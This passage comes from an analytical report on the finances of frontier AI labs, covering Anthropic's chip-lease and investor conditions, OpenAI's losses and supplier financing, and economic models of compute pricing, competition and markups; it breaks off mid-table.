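
amount owed = original amount × (1 + 0.09/4)ⁿ

A $10 billion note grows to $15.6 billion in five years. If Anthropic covered $2.1 billion of rent with notes every quarter for five years, it would borrow $42 billion and owe about $52 billion at the end.

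Notes issued while Anthropic is in breach of the agreement carry a 13% rate, at which $10 billion becomes $19 billion in five years. Anthropic has also put cash into a restricted account for Broadcom's benefit and may have to add more, according to KSL's *Exclusive-Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips*. Some defaults could make a substantial part of the lease payments due immediately and restrict Anthropic's use of the loan to pay them. Anthropic could therefore lose access to the financing when it is short of cash.

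The notes can convert into Anthropic shares, but holders would normally want to convert only if the shares were worth more than the debt. Anthropic could therefore settle much of the loan by issuing shares if it does well, but it will probably have to repay in cash if it does badly.

Broadcom profits from the chips and earns interest on the rent. It is also supporting a separate $63 billion arrangement in which a new company, funded by banks and the investment firm Blackstone, will buy Broadcom equipment and lease it to Anthropic from 2027. Broadcom promises in *Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley Announce Landmark $63 Billion* (2026) to support the equipment's resale value, up to the amount of the senior loans, which are repaid first. Those lenders should accept lower interest because they bear less of the risk that the chips will lose value. Broadcom can offer this support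 partly because its business is so profitable. If competition reduced its margins, it might lower its prices but also offer customers less credit, and a lab could then need more cash early on.

### Google's and Amazon's conditions

Google can tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets, according to Rijo. Forlini lists only $20 billion of potential Google financing, perhaps because the two counted different parts of the deal. Anthropic blacked out the targets in the public version of the contract, so investors cannot tell how hard they are to reach.

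A target of this kind can reward speed. Suppose Google would invest $5 billion once Anthropic's quarterly revenue reached $20 billion, and Anthropic was heading for $19.8 billion. Releasing a model two weeks sooner might bring in the missing $200 million and trigger the investment. A manager would then have a stronger reason to hurry than the extra sales alone would provide.

The incentive to meet the target is worth less than $5 billion, because Google would receive a stake in Anthropic in return for its money. If Anthropic missed the target, it could sell the same stake to someone else. If other investors paid 5% less than Google, missing the target would cost Anthropic $250 million, plus any damage to its reputation. But if investors were no longer willing to buy, Anthropic might be unable to replace Google's money. So the revenue targets would probably put the most pressure on a lab whose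 growth had already disappointed investors.

Amazon's funding depends on the delivery of computing capacity, measured in units that Anthropic also redacted. This condition gives Anthropic no direct reason to release a model early, since a chip counts the same whether Anthropic uses it for a product or a safety test. But it does reward Anthropic for taking on more chips, and so for committing to pay more rent. Amazon gains a customer for its Trainium chips and a stake in Anthropic, which Amazon has capped at 12%.

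Of the three conditions, only Google's directly rewards quick revenue. Broadcom's interest charges reward it slightly, since a lab that earns money sooner can pay more of its rent in cash. On a fully drawn loan of $42 billion, interest is $945 million a quarter. Anthropic earned that much revenue in about five days in the third quarter, so interest is unlikely to determine when it releases a model. The penalties for default would matter more, but only after a long run of bad results.

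### If revenue falls 20% short

A simplified example shows how fixed payments would affect Anthropic if sales disappointed. Suppose it plans for revenue of $100 billion in the year from October 2026 and owes its suppliers the $70.7 billion it has disclosed. Its adjusted profit margin of 15% suggests that its other cash costs were about $4.6 billion in the third quarter, so this example assumes $20 billion for the year. The plan would then produce $9.3 billion of cash.

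If revenue is 20% lower, at $80 billion, the payments stay the same and Anthropic loses $10.7 billion. If its compute costs fell in proportion to revenue, it would still make about $3.4 billion.

The payments are larger in the following years. Suppose that from October 2027 Anthropic plans for revenue of $150 billion a year, and that its other costs stay at $20 billion:

| Revenue | Cash result, first year | Total by the end of 2030 |
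|---|---|---|
| On plan | +$9 billion | +$51 billion |
| 20% below plan throughout | −$11 billion | −$67 billion |
| Stays at the third-quarter level | −$23 billion | −$248 billion |

At the end of September, Anthropic had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments and could borrow another $14.8 billion under an existing credit line. It could cover the 20% shortfall through 2030 and still have about $80 billion left. If revenue stopped growing, the company would run out of money in the summer of 2029.

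These totals leave out the supplier loans and the proceeds of the share sale. They assume that Anthropic cancels nothing, though it could leave the SpaceX contracts, for example. They also leave out any compute it has yet to order, which may make the first row look too favorable, because a lab that is meeting its targets will probably want more machines.

In this example, Anthropic would need about $137 billion of revenue a year to break even between late 2027 and 2030, twice its third-quarter rate. It would reach that level in two more quarters if it kept growing at the third quarter's 47%, or around the middle of 2028 if it grew 10% a quarter. Its growth had already slowed by two thirds in the third quarter, from 144% in the second, so the target may be harder to reach than the earlier growth suggests.

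In December 2025, Amodei said that Anthropic plans its compute purchases around a low-growth case, near the tenth percentile of what it expects, according to EconoTimes. If it still does, revenue 20% below its central forecast might remain above the level it planned for. But Anthropic signed its Google, Amazon and SpaceX contracts after he said this, and it has not disclosed which growth case it based them on.

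### How much pressure there is now

Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as showing a profitable company that has spent little of the money it raised. Anthropic had an operating loss in the third quarter, but its results fit that reading better when stock-based pay and the donation charges are excluded. On that measure, its profit was slightly larger than in the second quarter, although its margin fell from 19% to 15%.

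Anthropic has since sold shares to the public. *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (CBS News, 2026) reports that the sale raised a record $81.3 billion. Anthropic may not have received all of this, since the prospectus allowed existing shareholders to sell in the same offering and keep the proceeds. *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reports that the shares closed their first day at just over $97, on a day when US stock indexes hit seven-month lows. A 17% gain implies an offer price of about $83, above the $70 to $78 that Anthropic had proposed a week earlier, so investors were evidently willing to put in more money than it had asked for.

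With reserves of this size, a short delay for testing costs Anthropic little. If holding back a model for 30 days cost it a tenth of its revenue in that time, it would lose about $550 million at third-quarter rates, or less than 0.4% of its cash and available credit. Later in November, Anthropic postponed its next large training run by at least six weeks. If it shortens its safety tests in the next year, a shortage of cash would not explain the decision well.

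That could change toward the end of the decade, when the annual payments are larger and Anthropic may have spent much of its reserve on growth. Its managers also have to think about those payments now, because the models that will earn the money in 2028 depend on current research. The prospectus and its amendments can't show how much this affects the managers' release decisions.

Shareholders have limited power to make Anthropic commercialize faster. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) reports that a company owned by the founders has 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and that a trust whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic can choose a majority of the board. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh the public interest against shareholders' profits. Investors who dislike a delay can still sell their shares, which would make it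 more expensive for Anthropic to raise money. Suppliers have more direct power over a lab that runs short of cash. If Anthropic defaults on its chip lease, it could owe much of the remaining rent at once.

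## Investor disclosures and press reports: OpenAI's losses and chip financing

OpenAI spends far more than it earns, so it depends on new money from investors much more than Anthropic does. It is still private and has published no prospectus, so outsiders know its finances from leaked accounts, documents it gave investors and unnamed people who talk to reporters.

### Losses and cash burn

The most reliable figures are for 2025 and come from OpenAI's audited accounts. Zitron (2026) published them in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, and the *Financial Times* verified them independently.

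| Billions of dollars | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 3.7 | 13.1 |
| Cost of revenue | 2.7 | 7.5 |
| Research and development | 7.8 | 19.2 |
| Sales and marketing | 1.1 | 5.7 |
| Administration | 0.9 | 1.6 |
| Operating loss | 8.8 | 20.9 |

OpenAI lost $1.60 for each dollar of revenue in 2025, compared with $2.37 in 2024. Edwards (2026), in *OpenAI's financials have leaked, showing $21 billion in losses*, describes these figures as spending per dollar of revenue, but OpenAI spent $2.60 per dollar of revenue in 2025 and $3.37 in 2024.

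The accounts also show a net loss of $38.5 billion for 2025, which reflects a $41.6 billion non-cash charge from OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit company. TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026) removes the charge and arrives at an underlying loss of about $8 billion. The operating loss of $20.9 billion is a better guide because it never included the charge.

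OpenAI's revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, almost 50% more than in the second, but reports of its loss for the quarter differ. The *Wall Street Journal* saw documents showing an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, up from $10.1 billion, according to *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026). The *Financial Times* put the loss at $13.5 billion. The $2.6 billion difference is share-based pay, which the smaller figure excludes, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026).

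OpenAI expects its cash burn to be $45 billion in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026). The 2026 figure is about 80% above OpenAI's earlier forecast, which must have been around $25 billion. The 2027 figure accompanies a forecast that revenue will triple to about $105 billion, according to Dina's *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (2026).

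Only the 2024 and 2025 figures come from audited accounts, which became public through a leak. The quarterly results come from investor documents and unnamed sources, and probably had not been audited. The cash burn figures are OpenAI's projections, which unnamed people gave to reporters.

### How much of the loss went to suppliers

Microsoft received about half of what OpenAI spent in 2025. Zitron lists $10.6 billion for research and development, $6.0 billion toward the cost of revenue and $0.6 billion for other purposes, or $17.2 billion in all.

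If Nvidia's margin fell from 75% to 50% and cloud providers passed on the saving, a typical compute bill would fall by about 30%. OpenAI would have saved $5.2 billion on its payments to Microsoft, a quarter of its operating loss. If Nvidia and Microsoft had both given up their entire gross profit, roughly 70 cents of each dollar OpenAI paid, OpenAI would have saved $12 billion and still lost almost $9 billion. These estimates treat everything OpenAI paid Microsoft as rent for Nvidia machines, which probably overstates the savings, but they leave out what OpenAI paid other cloud companies.

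Anthropic's results also suggest that chip prices are only part of the explanation. In the third quarter, Anthropic's adjusted operating margin was 15%, while OpenAI's was −109%. Dina notes that the companies count revenue differently. Anthropic includes all sales made through its cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its share of some such sales. This accounting difference can't explain most of the gap. Free users probably explain more of it, because every free conversation uses compute. ChatGPT has over 900 million weekly users but only about 50 million subscribers, according to TechSpot.

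### Who pays for the data centers

OpenAI owns very little of the hardware it uses. *OpenAI's light balance sheet faces a hard IPO look* (Dina, 2026) reports that the company had no debt on March 31, 2026, and had spent $46 million on capital equipment that quarter. It also had about $665 billion of purchase commitments, mostly for compute. These do not count as debt because OpenAI owes the money only as suppliers deliver the capacity.

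Under such a contract, a cloud company raises the money, buys the chips and builds or leases the data center. OpenAI promises to rent the machines for years, and the cloud company's lenders rely on that promise. OpenAI starts paying when the machines are ready. Its largest announced or reported contracts date from 2025 and early 2026:

| Supplier | Amount | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | $300 billion | About five years |
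| Microsoft | $250 billion | Cloud services from Azure |
| Amazon | $138 billion | $38 billion over seven years, then another $100 billion over eight |
| CoreWeave | $22 billion | Three contracts signed during 2025 |

Oracle's contract supplies much of Stargate, a data center project that OpenAI, Oracle and the Japanese investor SoftBank announced in January 2025. CoreWeave is a smaller cloud company that rents out Nvidia chips. Amazon added the second part of its contract in February 2026, when it also agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI. The four contracts total about $710 billion. This is more than the commitments in OpenAI's accounts, perhaps because companies like to announce the maximum.

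OpenAI's spending plans have grown since then. In February 2026 it told investors it would spend around $600 billion on compute by 2030. Stan (2026, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*) reports that a July presentation put compute and infrastructure at $856 billion for 2026 to 2030, but notes that this figure may cover more kinds of spending. Parekh (2026, *Anthropic’s $517B vs OpenAI’s $750B Compute Race*) reports a forecast of $750 billion and treats the $665 billion as an earlier forecast rather than a total of signed contracts. How much OpenAI must pay by 2030 is therefore uncertain, and the $856 billion is a plan that it could still cut.

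Parekh also reports that OpenAI wants 30 gigawatts of capacity by 2030. At $50 billion or more per gigawatt, building it would cost at least $1.5 trillion, far more than OpenAI could pay upfront. Between May and July, OpenAI lowered its projected cash burn for 2026 to 2030 from $305 billion to $278 billion while planning to spend more on compute. It was able to do this because its partners finance much of the construction.

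### Nvidia's $100 billion plan

In September 2025, OpenAI and Nvidia announced a letter of intent (OpenAI, 2025). Under it, OpenAI would install at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems, starting in the second half of 2026, and Nvidia would invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI as each gigawatt came into use. Split evenly, the full investment would have been $10 billion per gigawatt.

The letter did not bind either company. In December, Colette Kress told investors that "we still haven't completed a definitive agreement," Fortune (2025) reported. Nvidia warned in its quarterly filing, quoted by Wccftech, that there was "no assurance" of one. By the end of January, the plan had stalled. Fortune (2026) cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that Jensen Huang had privately criticized a lack of discipline in OpenAI's business.

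Huang said publicly that the $100 billion investment was "never a commitment," according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Investment Wasn’t ‘a Commitment,’ Nvidia’s Huang Says* (2026). Tech Times' *NVIDIA OpenAI Investment Shrinks From $100B to $30B* (2026) reports that Nvidia instead bought $30 billion of shares in OpenAI's next funding round. *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026) reports that the round raised $122 billion and valued OpenAI at $852 billion. At that valuation, Nvidia's money bought about 3.5% of the company.

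### A discount paid in shares

Critics call such deals circular financing because the supplier's investment can return to it as chip purchases. The September plan is a useful example, though Nvidia dropped it.

Nvidia can sell about $40 billion of its newest equipment into a one-gigawatt data center. Suppose a cloud provider buys that equipment for OpenAI to use, Nvidia buys $10 billion of OpenAI's shares, and OpenAI puts the money toward its rent. Nvidia has then exchanged $40 billion of equipment for $30 billion in cash and a stake in OpenAI.

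This looks like a 25% discount, but OpenAI has given up part of the company to get it. The size of the real discount depends on what the shares are worth. At a 74.8% margin, the equipment costs Nvidia about $10.1 billion to produce:

| True value of the shares | What Nvidia receives in total | Nvidia's effective margin |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $30 billion | 66% |
| $5 billion | $35 billion | 71% |
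| $10 billion | $40 billion | 75% |
| $20 billion | $50 billion | 80% |

If the shares are worth what Nvidia paid, OpenAI gets no discount, because it has sold shares at a fair price and spent the proceeds on chips. The deal lowers the price of the chips only if Nvidia overpays for the shares, or if OpenAI couldn't have sold them to another investor on similar terms. In all four cases, Nvidia would report a $40 billion sale at a 75% margin, because it records the shares separately as an investment. Its reported margin can therefore stay high while it effectively charges a favored customer less.

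The timing of the payments is also different from an ordinary price cut. At $4.29 per accelerator-hour and 350,000 accelerators per gigawatt, OpenAI would pay about $13 billion a year in rent. Over five years, Nvidia could help with $10 billion of that either by investing at the start or by charging less for the equipment. If the provider passed on the price cut evenly, OpenAI would have to find these amounts from other sources:

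| | Nvidia invests $10 billion | Nvidia cuts its price by $10 billion |
|---|---|---|
| First year | $3 billion | $11 billion |
| Each of the next four years | $13 billion | $11 billion |
| Five-year total | $55 billion | $55 billion |

With the investment, OpenAI needs little revenue from the new data center in the first year. From the second year on, it needs $2 billion more revenue a year than it would after a price cut. It has also sold some of its shares.

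A lab will need even more money later if the investment leads it to rent machines it could not otherwise have afforded. Without Nvidia's $10 billion, the lab might never have signed the contract and would then owe nothing in the second year. Ten gigawatts would cost about $130 billion a year to rent, ten times OpenAI's revenue in 2025. Nvidia's $100 billion would have covered roughly nine months of that rent. Nvidia planned to pay as the systems came into use, so OpenAI would also have had to keep expanding to receive the money.

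Circular financing can still be a good bargain for the lab. If customers want the extra compute, revenue will arrive before the later rent falls due. If they don't, Nvidia loses its money along with other shareholders, whereas a bank would still expect repayment. The danger is that a lab builds its spending around supplier money that may stop. OpenAI announced a plan for up to $100 billion but received only $30 billion, though probably with fewer conditions.

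### AMD's warrants and OpenAI's own chip

In October 2025 OpenAI agreed to install 6 gigawatts of AMD accelerators. In return, AMD granted it warrants to buy up to 160 million AMD shares, about a tenth of the company, at one cent each. Nvidia, by contrast, bought shares in OpenAI.

OpenAI earns the first batch of warrants with the first gigawatt, which the companies scheduled to begin in the second half of 2026, and later batches as its purchases rise toward 6 gigawatts. AMD's share price must also reach a series of targets, the last of them $600, and OpenAI must meet technical and commercial milestones.

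At $600 a share, the full grant would be worth $96 billion, or $16 billion per gigawatt. If a gigawatt of AMD equipment cost $40 billion, that would be a 40% discount. OpenAI gives up none of its own shares. AMD's existing shareholders bear the cost because their ownership is diluted. Accounting rules generally treat shares given to a customer as a price cut, so the warrants, unlike Nvidia's investment, should reduce AMD's reported revenue and margin.

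OpenAI could sell the AMD shares to pay its compute bills. But they would probably be worth least when OpenAI most needed the money, because AMD's share price depends partly on whether labs can keep buying chips. Other suppliers' shares have already fallen after bad news about OpenAI. On December 4, 2026, after a report that OpenAI's revenue had stopped growing, CoreWeave's shares fell 12% and Nvidia's 8% (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*). Huang's appearance before a Senate committee the day before was also hurting Nvidia's shares.

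OpenAI is also designing its own accelerator with Broadcom. In October 2025 the two companies announced that they would install 10 gigawatts of these chips by the end of 2029. OpenAI could save money if Broadcom takes a lower margin than Nvidia, as it probably does on Google's TPUs. But OpenAI has to pay for design work years before it knows how well the chip performs, and it has to order large numbers of chips to recover that cost. Broadcom announced no investment in OpenAI with the deal, though it has since agreed to lend to Anthropic.

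### How long the money lasts

A person familiar with OpenAI's finances told Forlini that the company has $130 billion on its balance sheet, though some of that may not be cash. OpenAI ended 2025 with about $25 billion in cash and then raised $122 billion. If it burned cash at a rate of $45 billion a year, it would have used about $41 billion by the end of November, leaving about $106 billion. The other $24 billion or so could be other assets or money it has raised since.

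Even $130 billion of cash would not be enough for OpenAI's plans. If the company burns a total of $85 billion in 2026 and 2027, and the July projection of $278 billion through 2030 holds, it will burn another $193 billion between 2028 and 2030, or about $64 billion a year. Without new funding, it would run out of cash in the spring of 2029. The July projection is probably too low, given how much this year's burn has exceeded the earlier forecast.

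Those figures assume that revenue grows as planned. If OpenAI earned $50 billion in 2027 instead of $105 billion but still spent as planned, it would burn $95 billion that year and have about $30 billion left at year-end. It could burn less by canceling or postponing some compute, but the terms of its contracts are mostly private.

OpenAI can therefore pay its bills for the next year, but it has to persuade investors to provide more money well before it runs out, and they have become harder to persuade. Dina reports that OpenAI was still trying in December to complete a reduced funding round of $20 billion, and that it has no rating from the major credit agencies, which makes borrowing expensive. OpenAI plans to sell shares to the public in 2027. Weak revenue in the months before that sale could lower its share price, so OpenAI has a reason to increase revenue quickly even with a large reserve.

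### Advertising, business customers and the revenue dispute

OpenAI began showing advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026. Landymore (2026) recalls in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had earlier called the idea "unsettling" and a "last resort." In August the company said advertising had reached $1 billion in annualized revenue, only about 2% of the total it reported for September.

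When OpenAI announced the advertisements in January, it said they would let more people use ChatGPT with fewer limits or without paying. Landymore describes them as a broken promise that brought in revenue. Both accounts are compatible with pressure from compute costs, because serving free users costs money. Cheaper compute would have lowered that cost and made advertising less necessary. But OpenAI might have wanted the income anyway, as other companies with hundreds of millions of free users do.

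OpenAI has also pursued business customers. Its president, Greg Brockman, said in November that this business had doubled in the third quarter and now supplied more than half of revenue, according to 金融界. OpenAI told Forlini that it was becoming an "increasingly diversified business." TechSpot infers that high costs forced OpenAI to narrow its focus, citing the closure of its video model Sora and a greater emphasis on developers and businesses.

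Rivalry with Anthropic is at least as good an explanation. OpenAI cut its prices to win business customers. A company in urgent need of cash would hesitate to do that unless it expected much higher sales. OpenAI may also have cut prices to make use of idle rented machines.

The dispute over annualized revenue began in October, when OpenAI reported about $50 billion. Landymore writes that this was $20 billion less than it had told investors a month earlier. The higher number may have been a year-end target. At the end of November annualized revenue was still about $50 billion, 20% below OpenAI's internal expectation. That expectation was therefore roughly $62 billion, which would fit a rise from $50 billion in September to $70 billion in December.

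OpenAI's method of calculating annualized revenue is open to dispute. Landymore (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* that the company combines income from current subscriptions with a yearly projection of what customers will pay for usage. A lab that earns $2 billion a month from subscriptions and $1 billion from usage would have annualized revenue of $36 billion. If usage revenue rose to $1.5 billion in a busy month, the figure would jump to $42 billion, even if the increase were temporary. OpenAI declined to tell Forlini how it calculates the number.

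The $50 billion is at least consistent with the quarterly results. OpenAI's revenue was about $5.7 billion in the first quarter, $6.7 billion in the second and $10 billion in the third. At a steady $50 billion a year, it would take in $12.5 billion in the fourth, for a total of almost $35 billion, which matches its current forecast for 2026. So the evidence suggests that OpenAI overestimated its growth, and gives little reason to think it invented revenue.

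Investors saw the lower figure as a sign that AI companies' businesses were weaker than their managers claimed. The *Wall Street Journal*'s sources partly blamed the poor reception of GPT-6.2, OpenAI's newest model. OpenAI responded that it was still in the "very early stages" of realizing the technology's economic potential, and mentioned advertising and cybersecurity products as sources of growth. OpenAI can expand advertising without releasing a new model, but it probably needs a better model to win back customers who disliked GPT-6.2. Its need for revenue therefore gives it a direct reason to release that model sooner.

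## Economic models: what a lab does when compute gets cheaper

A fall in the price of compute lowers a lab's bill only if the lab doesn't buy much more in response. Economists measure that response with the price elasticity of demand, ε, which is the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when the price falls by one percent.

### From price to spending

If the elasticity is the same at every price, the quantity a lab buys is proportional to price^(−ε). Its spending is the price times the quantity:

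spending ∝ price × price^(−ε) = price^(1 − ε)

Halving the price then has these effects:

| Elasticity (ε) | Compute bought | Spending |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Unchanged | Falls 50% |
| 0.5 | Rises 41% | Falls 29% |
| 1 | Doubles | Unchanged |
| 1.5 | Rises 183% | Rises 41% |

If a fall in Nvidia's margin to 50% made compute 30% cheaper, the lab's compute bill would fall by the full 30% only at an elasticity of zero. The bill would fall 16% at an elasticity of 0.5 and rise 20% at 1.5.

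Economists call the extra use a rebound effect. When it exceeds the saving, they call it the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who observed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had increased coal consumption. The same formula applies to efficiency gains. If a better algorithm halves the compute needed for each answer, a lab's total compute and its bill rise only if ε is above 1. If chips get cheaper instead, the lab uses more compute whenever ε is above 0, but its bill still rises only if ε is above 1.

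*Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025) argues that demand for computing has no natural limit, because reasoning models keep giving better answers as they use more computing. The historical evidence is less clear. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress likely spurs more spending on compute, not less* points out that most studies of energy efficiency find that the extra use it encourages is too small to raise total consumption. Spending on computers rose to about 1% of GDP by 2000 as computing became cheaper, then fell as a share of GDP. Epoch AI still expects spending on AI compute to grow, mainly because AI could replace human labor, a much larger market than computers ever had.

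### A lab that spends all it can raise

A lab that can raise $10 billion a year for compute and spends all of it gets 2.5 billion accelerator-hours at $4 an hour and 5 billion at $2. Halving the price doubles the quantity, so the lab behaves as if ε = 1. Its compute bill stays the same, and so does the revenue it needs.

Labs have a reason to behave this way, because their rivals get the same discount. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) describes a market in which customers care how a lab's model compares with its competitors. One lab's progress lowers the value of every other lab's model, so each must keep investing just to hold its position. The paper assumes that customers make this comparison, so it can't show how strong the effect is in practice. Patel guesses that a lab would stay profitable for only two months after it stopped training. If he is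 right, the effect is very strong.

The budget can also change with the price, because investors may offer more money if cheaper chips make large training runs look more worthwhile. A lab whose budget grew from $10 billion to $12 billion when the price halved would behave as if ε were about 1.26. A lab with no electricity or buildings for more machines would behave as if ε were 0 and keep the whole saving.

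Growth in the size of training runs can outweigh a fall in the price of compute. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026) assumes that the compute in a frontier training run grows 2.5-fold a year while the cost of each calculation falls 25% a year, or only 10% if memory stays scarce. A run that costs $1.5 billion in 2026 then costs $18 billion in 2030, or $38 billion with the shortage. Cheaper hardware saves $20 billion on the 2030 run, but that run still costs twelve times as much as the 2026 one. The scenario uses the same growth in compute in both cases, so it leaves out any rebound, such as a lab spending the $20 billion on a larger run instead of saving it.

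A lab that kept the savings from cheaper compute would need much less revenue to satisfy its investors. Peterson (2026), in *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?*, calculated the annual revenue OpenAI and Anthropic must reach in ten years to justify their spring 2026 valuations of $852 billion and $965 billion. If they eventually keep 25% of revenue as cash and investors discount future cash at 15% a year, OpenAI needs $1.32 trillion and Anthropic $1.47 trillion. At a 40% cash margin, the figures drop by about two fifths, to $797 billion and $879 billion. For a lab that spends half its revenue on compute, a 30% cut in the compute bill would be enough to raise the margin from 25% to 40%, as long as competition didn't force it to pass the savings on to customers.

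### Estimates of elasticity

The available estimates mostly concern the labs' customers, who pay by the token, a short piece of text that a model reads or writes. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) uses data from OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives developers access to many models. Several companies may run the same open-source model at different prices, so the researchers could compare prices while holding the model's quality constant. They found that a provider whose price was 1% lower sold about 1.11% more tokens.

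That figure is too high for the whole market, because a provider that cuts its price takes customers from others running the same model. OpenRouter's software also sends some requests to cheaper providers automatically. Demirer and colleagues concluded that the market's short-run elasticity is substantially smaller, so a price cut would probably reduce total spending at first.

*Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market* (Lisk, 2026), a student thesis, groups each company's models into quality tiers and estimates an elasticity of 0.78, or 1.10 under a different assumption about how many potential purchases customers make elsewhere or not at all. Anthropic compared tasks that cost its business customers different amounts and found that a 1% higher cost went with 0.29% less use, a result it called preliminary. *Efficiency vs Demand in AI Electricity* (2026) uses elasticities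 of 0.2 to 0.7 in an energy model, but these are assumptions based on other internet services.

| Source | Elasticity | Spending if the price halves |
|---|---|---|
| *Efficiency vs Demand in AI Electricity* (assumed) | 0.2 to 0.7 | Falls 19% to 43% |
| Anthropic | 0.29 | Falls 39% |
| Lisk | 0.78 or 1.10 | Falls 14% or rises 7% |
| Demirer and colleagues | 1.11 | Rises 8% |

Customers may respond more strongly over several years. Zhang and Zhang argue that cheaper tokens lead developers to redesign their software to reason longer and use more tools, which pushes the elasticity above 1. *Tokens are getting cheaper, but companies are spending even more on AI* (Rogelberg, 2026) cites the consultancy Bain's estimate that token costs halved during 2025 while use grew 450%. Taken at face value, this implies an elasticity of about 2.5. But models also improved that year, and customers would have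 used many more tokens even at the old price.

None of these numbers applies directly to research, which takes up nearly three quarters of Anthropic's compute. Suppose a lab spends $3 billion a year on serving customers and $7 billion on research, the price of compute halves, and the lab passes the saving on to customers whose price elasticity is 0.29. Serving them now costs $1.8 billion. If the lab still spends $7 billion on research, its total bill falls by only 12%. The lab's decision about research spending matters far more than its customers' response, especially since extra research brings in no revenue until a later model.

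### Entry by new labs

Training is a large fixed cost, so a new lab needs many customers to spread it over. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) treats this as a barrier to entry. Cheaper compute lowers the barrier, and the labs that enter then compete with existing labs for the same customers.

How much this hurts established labs depends on whether the newcomers reach the frontier. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes two effects of cheaper training. An access effect lets more companies reach a given level of performance. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. A performance effect lets every company do better with the same budget, so the companies with the largest budgets stay ahead unless performance nears a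 ceiling.

The frontier has advanced fast enough to keep most newcomers behind it. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) cites Epoch AI's estimate that the cost of final training runs for frontier models has grown 3.5-fold a year since 2020, although any fixed level of capability soon becomes cheap. Demirer and colleagues counted 43 companies with models on OpenRouter at the start of 2025 and 85 by December. Most of the newcomers made open-source models, while the number of companies with closed models barely changed.

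Labs behind the frontier can still reduce a leader's earnings. Toulouse School of Economics' *How should AI be priced?* describes an economic model in which customers with simple needs switch to cheap open-source AI and those with demanding needs stay with the leader. The leader's best response is to cut prices for the customers in between. According to *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026), in May 2024 competition overtook technology as the main cause of falling prices. The paper also estimates that a 1% lower training cost is associated with a 0.43% lower price for using the model. If the same relationship held when cheaper compute reduced training costs, halving those costs would lower the price by 26%.

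A simple example sets the effect of entry against the relief from lower costs. Four labs share a market that leaves them $40 billion a year after the cost of serving customers. Each spends $10 billion on research and makes no profit. Research compute then halves in price, so each lab needs only $5 billion to keep up. In this example, every new lab drives down prices enough to reduce the market's total by $5 billion:

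| Number of labs | Market total | Share per lab | Profit with research at $5 billion | Profit with research still at $10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | $40 billion | $10 billion | $5 billion | Nothing |
| 5 | $35 billion | $7 billion | $2 billion | −$3 billion |
| 6 | $30 billion | $5 billion | Nothing | −$5 billion |

One new lab removes more than half of the relief, and two remove all of it. In practice, a new frontier lab also needs skilled researchers, data and customers, so established labs might keep most of the saving for years. A lab that can't get the lower price is in the worst position, because it loses revenue like the others but gets no relief.

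### Locked into an old price

Long contracts can put a lab in that position. Suppose a lab has committed to paying $10 billion a year for 2.5 billion accelerator-hours at $4 each, enough to run about 285,000 accelerators continuously. The market price then falls to $2.50, and a rival without a contract pays $6.25 billion for the same capacity.

The committed lab still pays $10 billion for compute, but it is under more pressure than before because its rival now pays $3.75 billion less for the same amount. If both labs have revenue of $12 billion and other costs of $1 billion, each made $1 billion before compute got cheaper. The rival can now cut its own prices by 20%, sell the same amount and still make $2.35 billion. If the committed lab matches the cut, it loses $1.4 billion. The rival could instead keep its prices the same and spend the $3.75 billion on compute for research, which would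 give it 60% more compute than the committed lab for the same $10 billion.

A minimum payment in dollars, like those in Anthropic's contracts with Google and Amazon, does less harm if the lab pays market rates. At $2.50 an hour, $10 billion buys 4 billion hours, so the lab can buy as much compute as a rival that spends the same amount.

The problem is also smaller for a lab that has committed only part of its capacity. If the lab in the example had three quarters of its hours under contract, it would save about $940 million on the rest. It could rent out machines it didn't need, but at the new price it would recover only $2.50 of every $4 it pays for them. If a fifth of its contracts expired each year and it renewed them at $2.50, its bill would fall by $750 million a year and match the rival's after five years.

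The same contract would help the lab if prices rose. At a market price of $5.50, the rival would pay $13.75 billion and the committed lab would have the $3.75 billion advantage. A lab that expects scarcity may therefore be right to sign a long contract, even though it would pay more than the market price if compute became cheap.

### Successive markups

Successive markups compound, as they do in the B200's supply chain. The final price can be higher than a single monopoly would charge, and the companies can make less total profit than that monopoly would.

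Suppose customers buy 100 − *P* units of an AI service at a price of *P* dollars, and each unit costs $20 in chip production. A single company that made the chips and sold the service would do best to charge $60 and sell 40 units. If the chip maker is separate, its best price to the lab is $60. The lab treats that $60 as its cost and charges customers $80. A cloud provider between them, adding its own markup, would raise the price to $90.

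| Who sells | Final price | Units sold | Chip maker's profit | Cloud provider's profit | Lab's profit | Total profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
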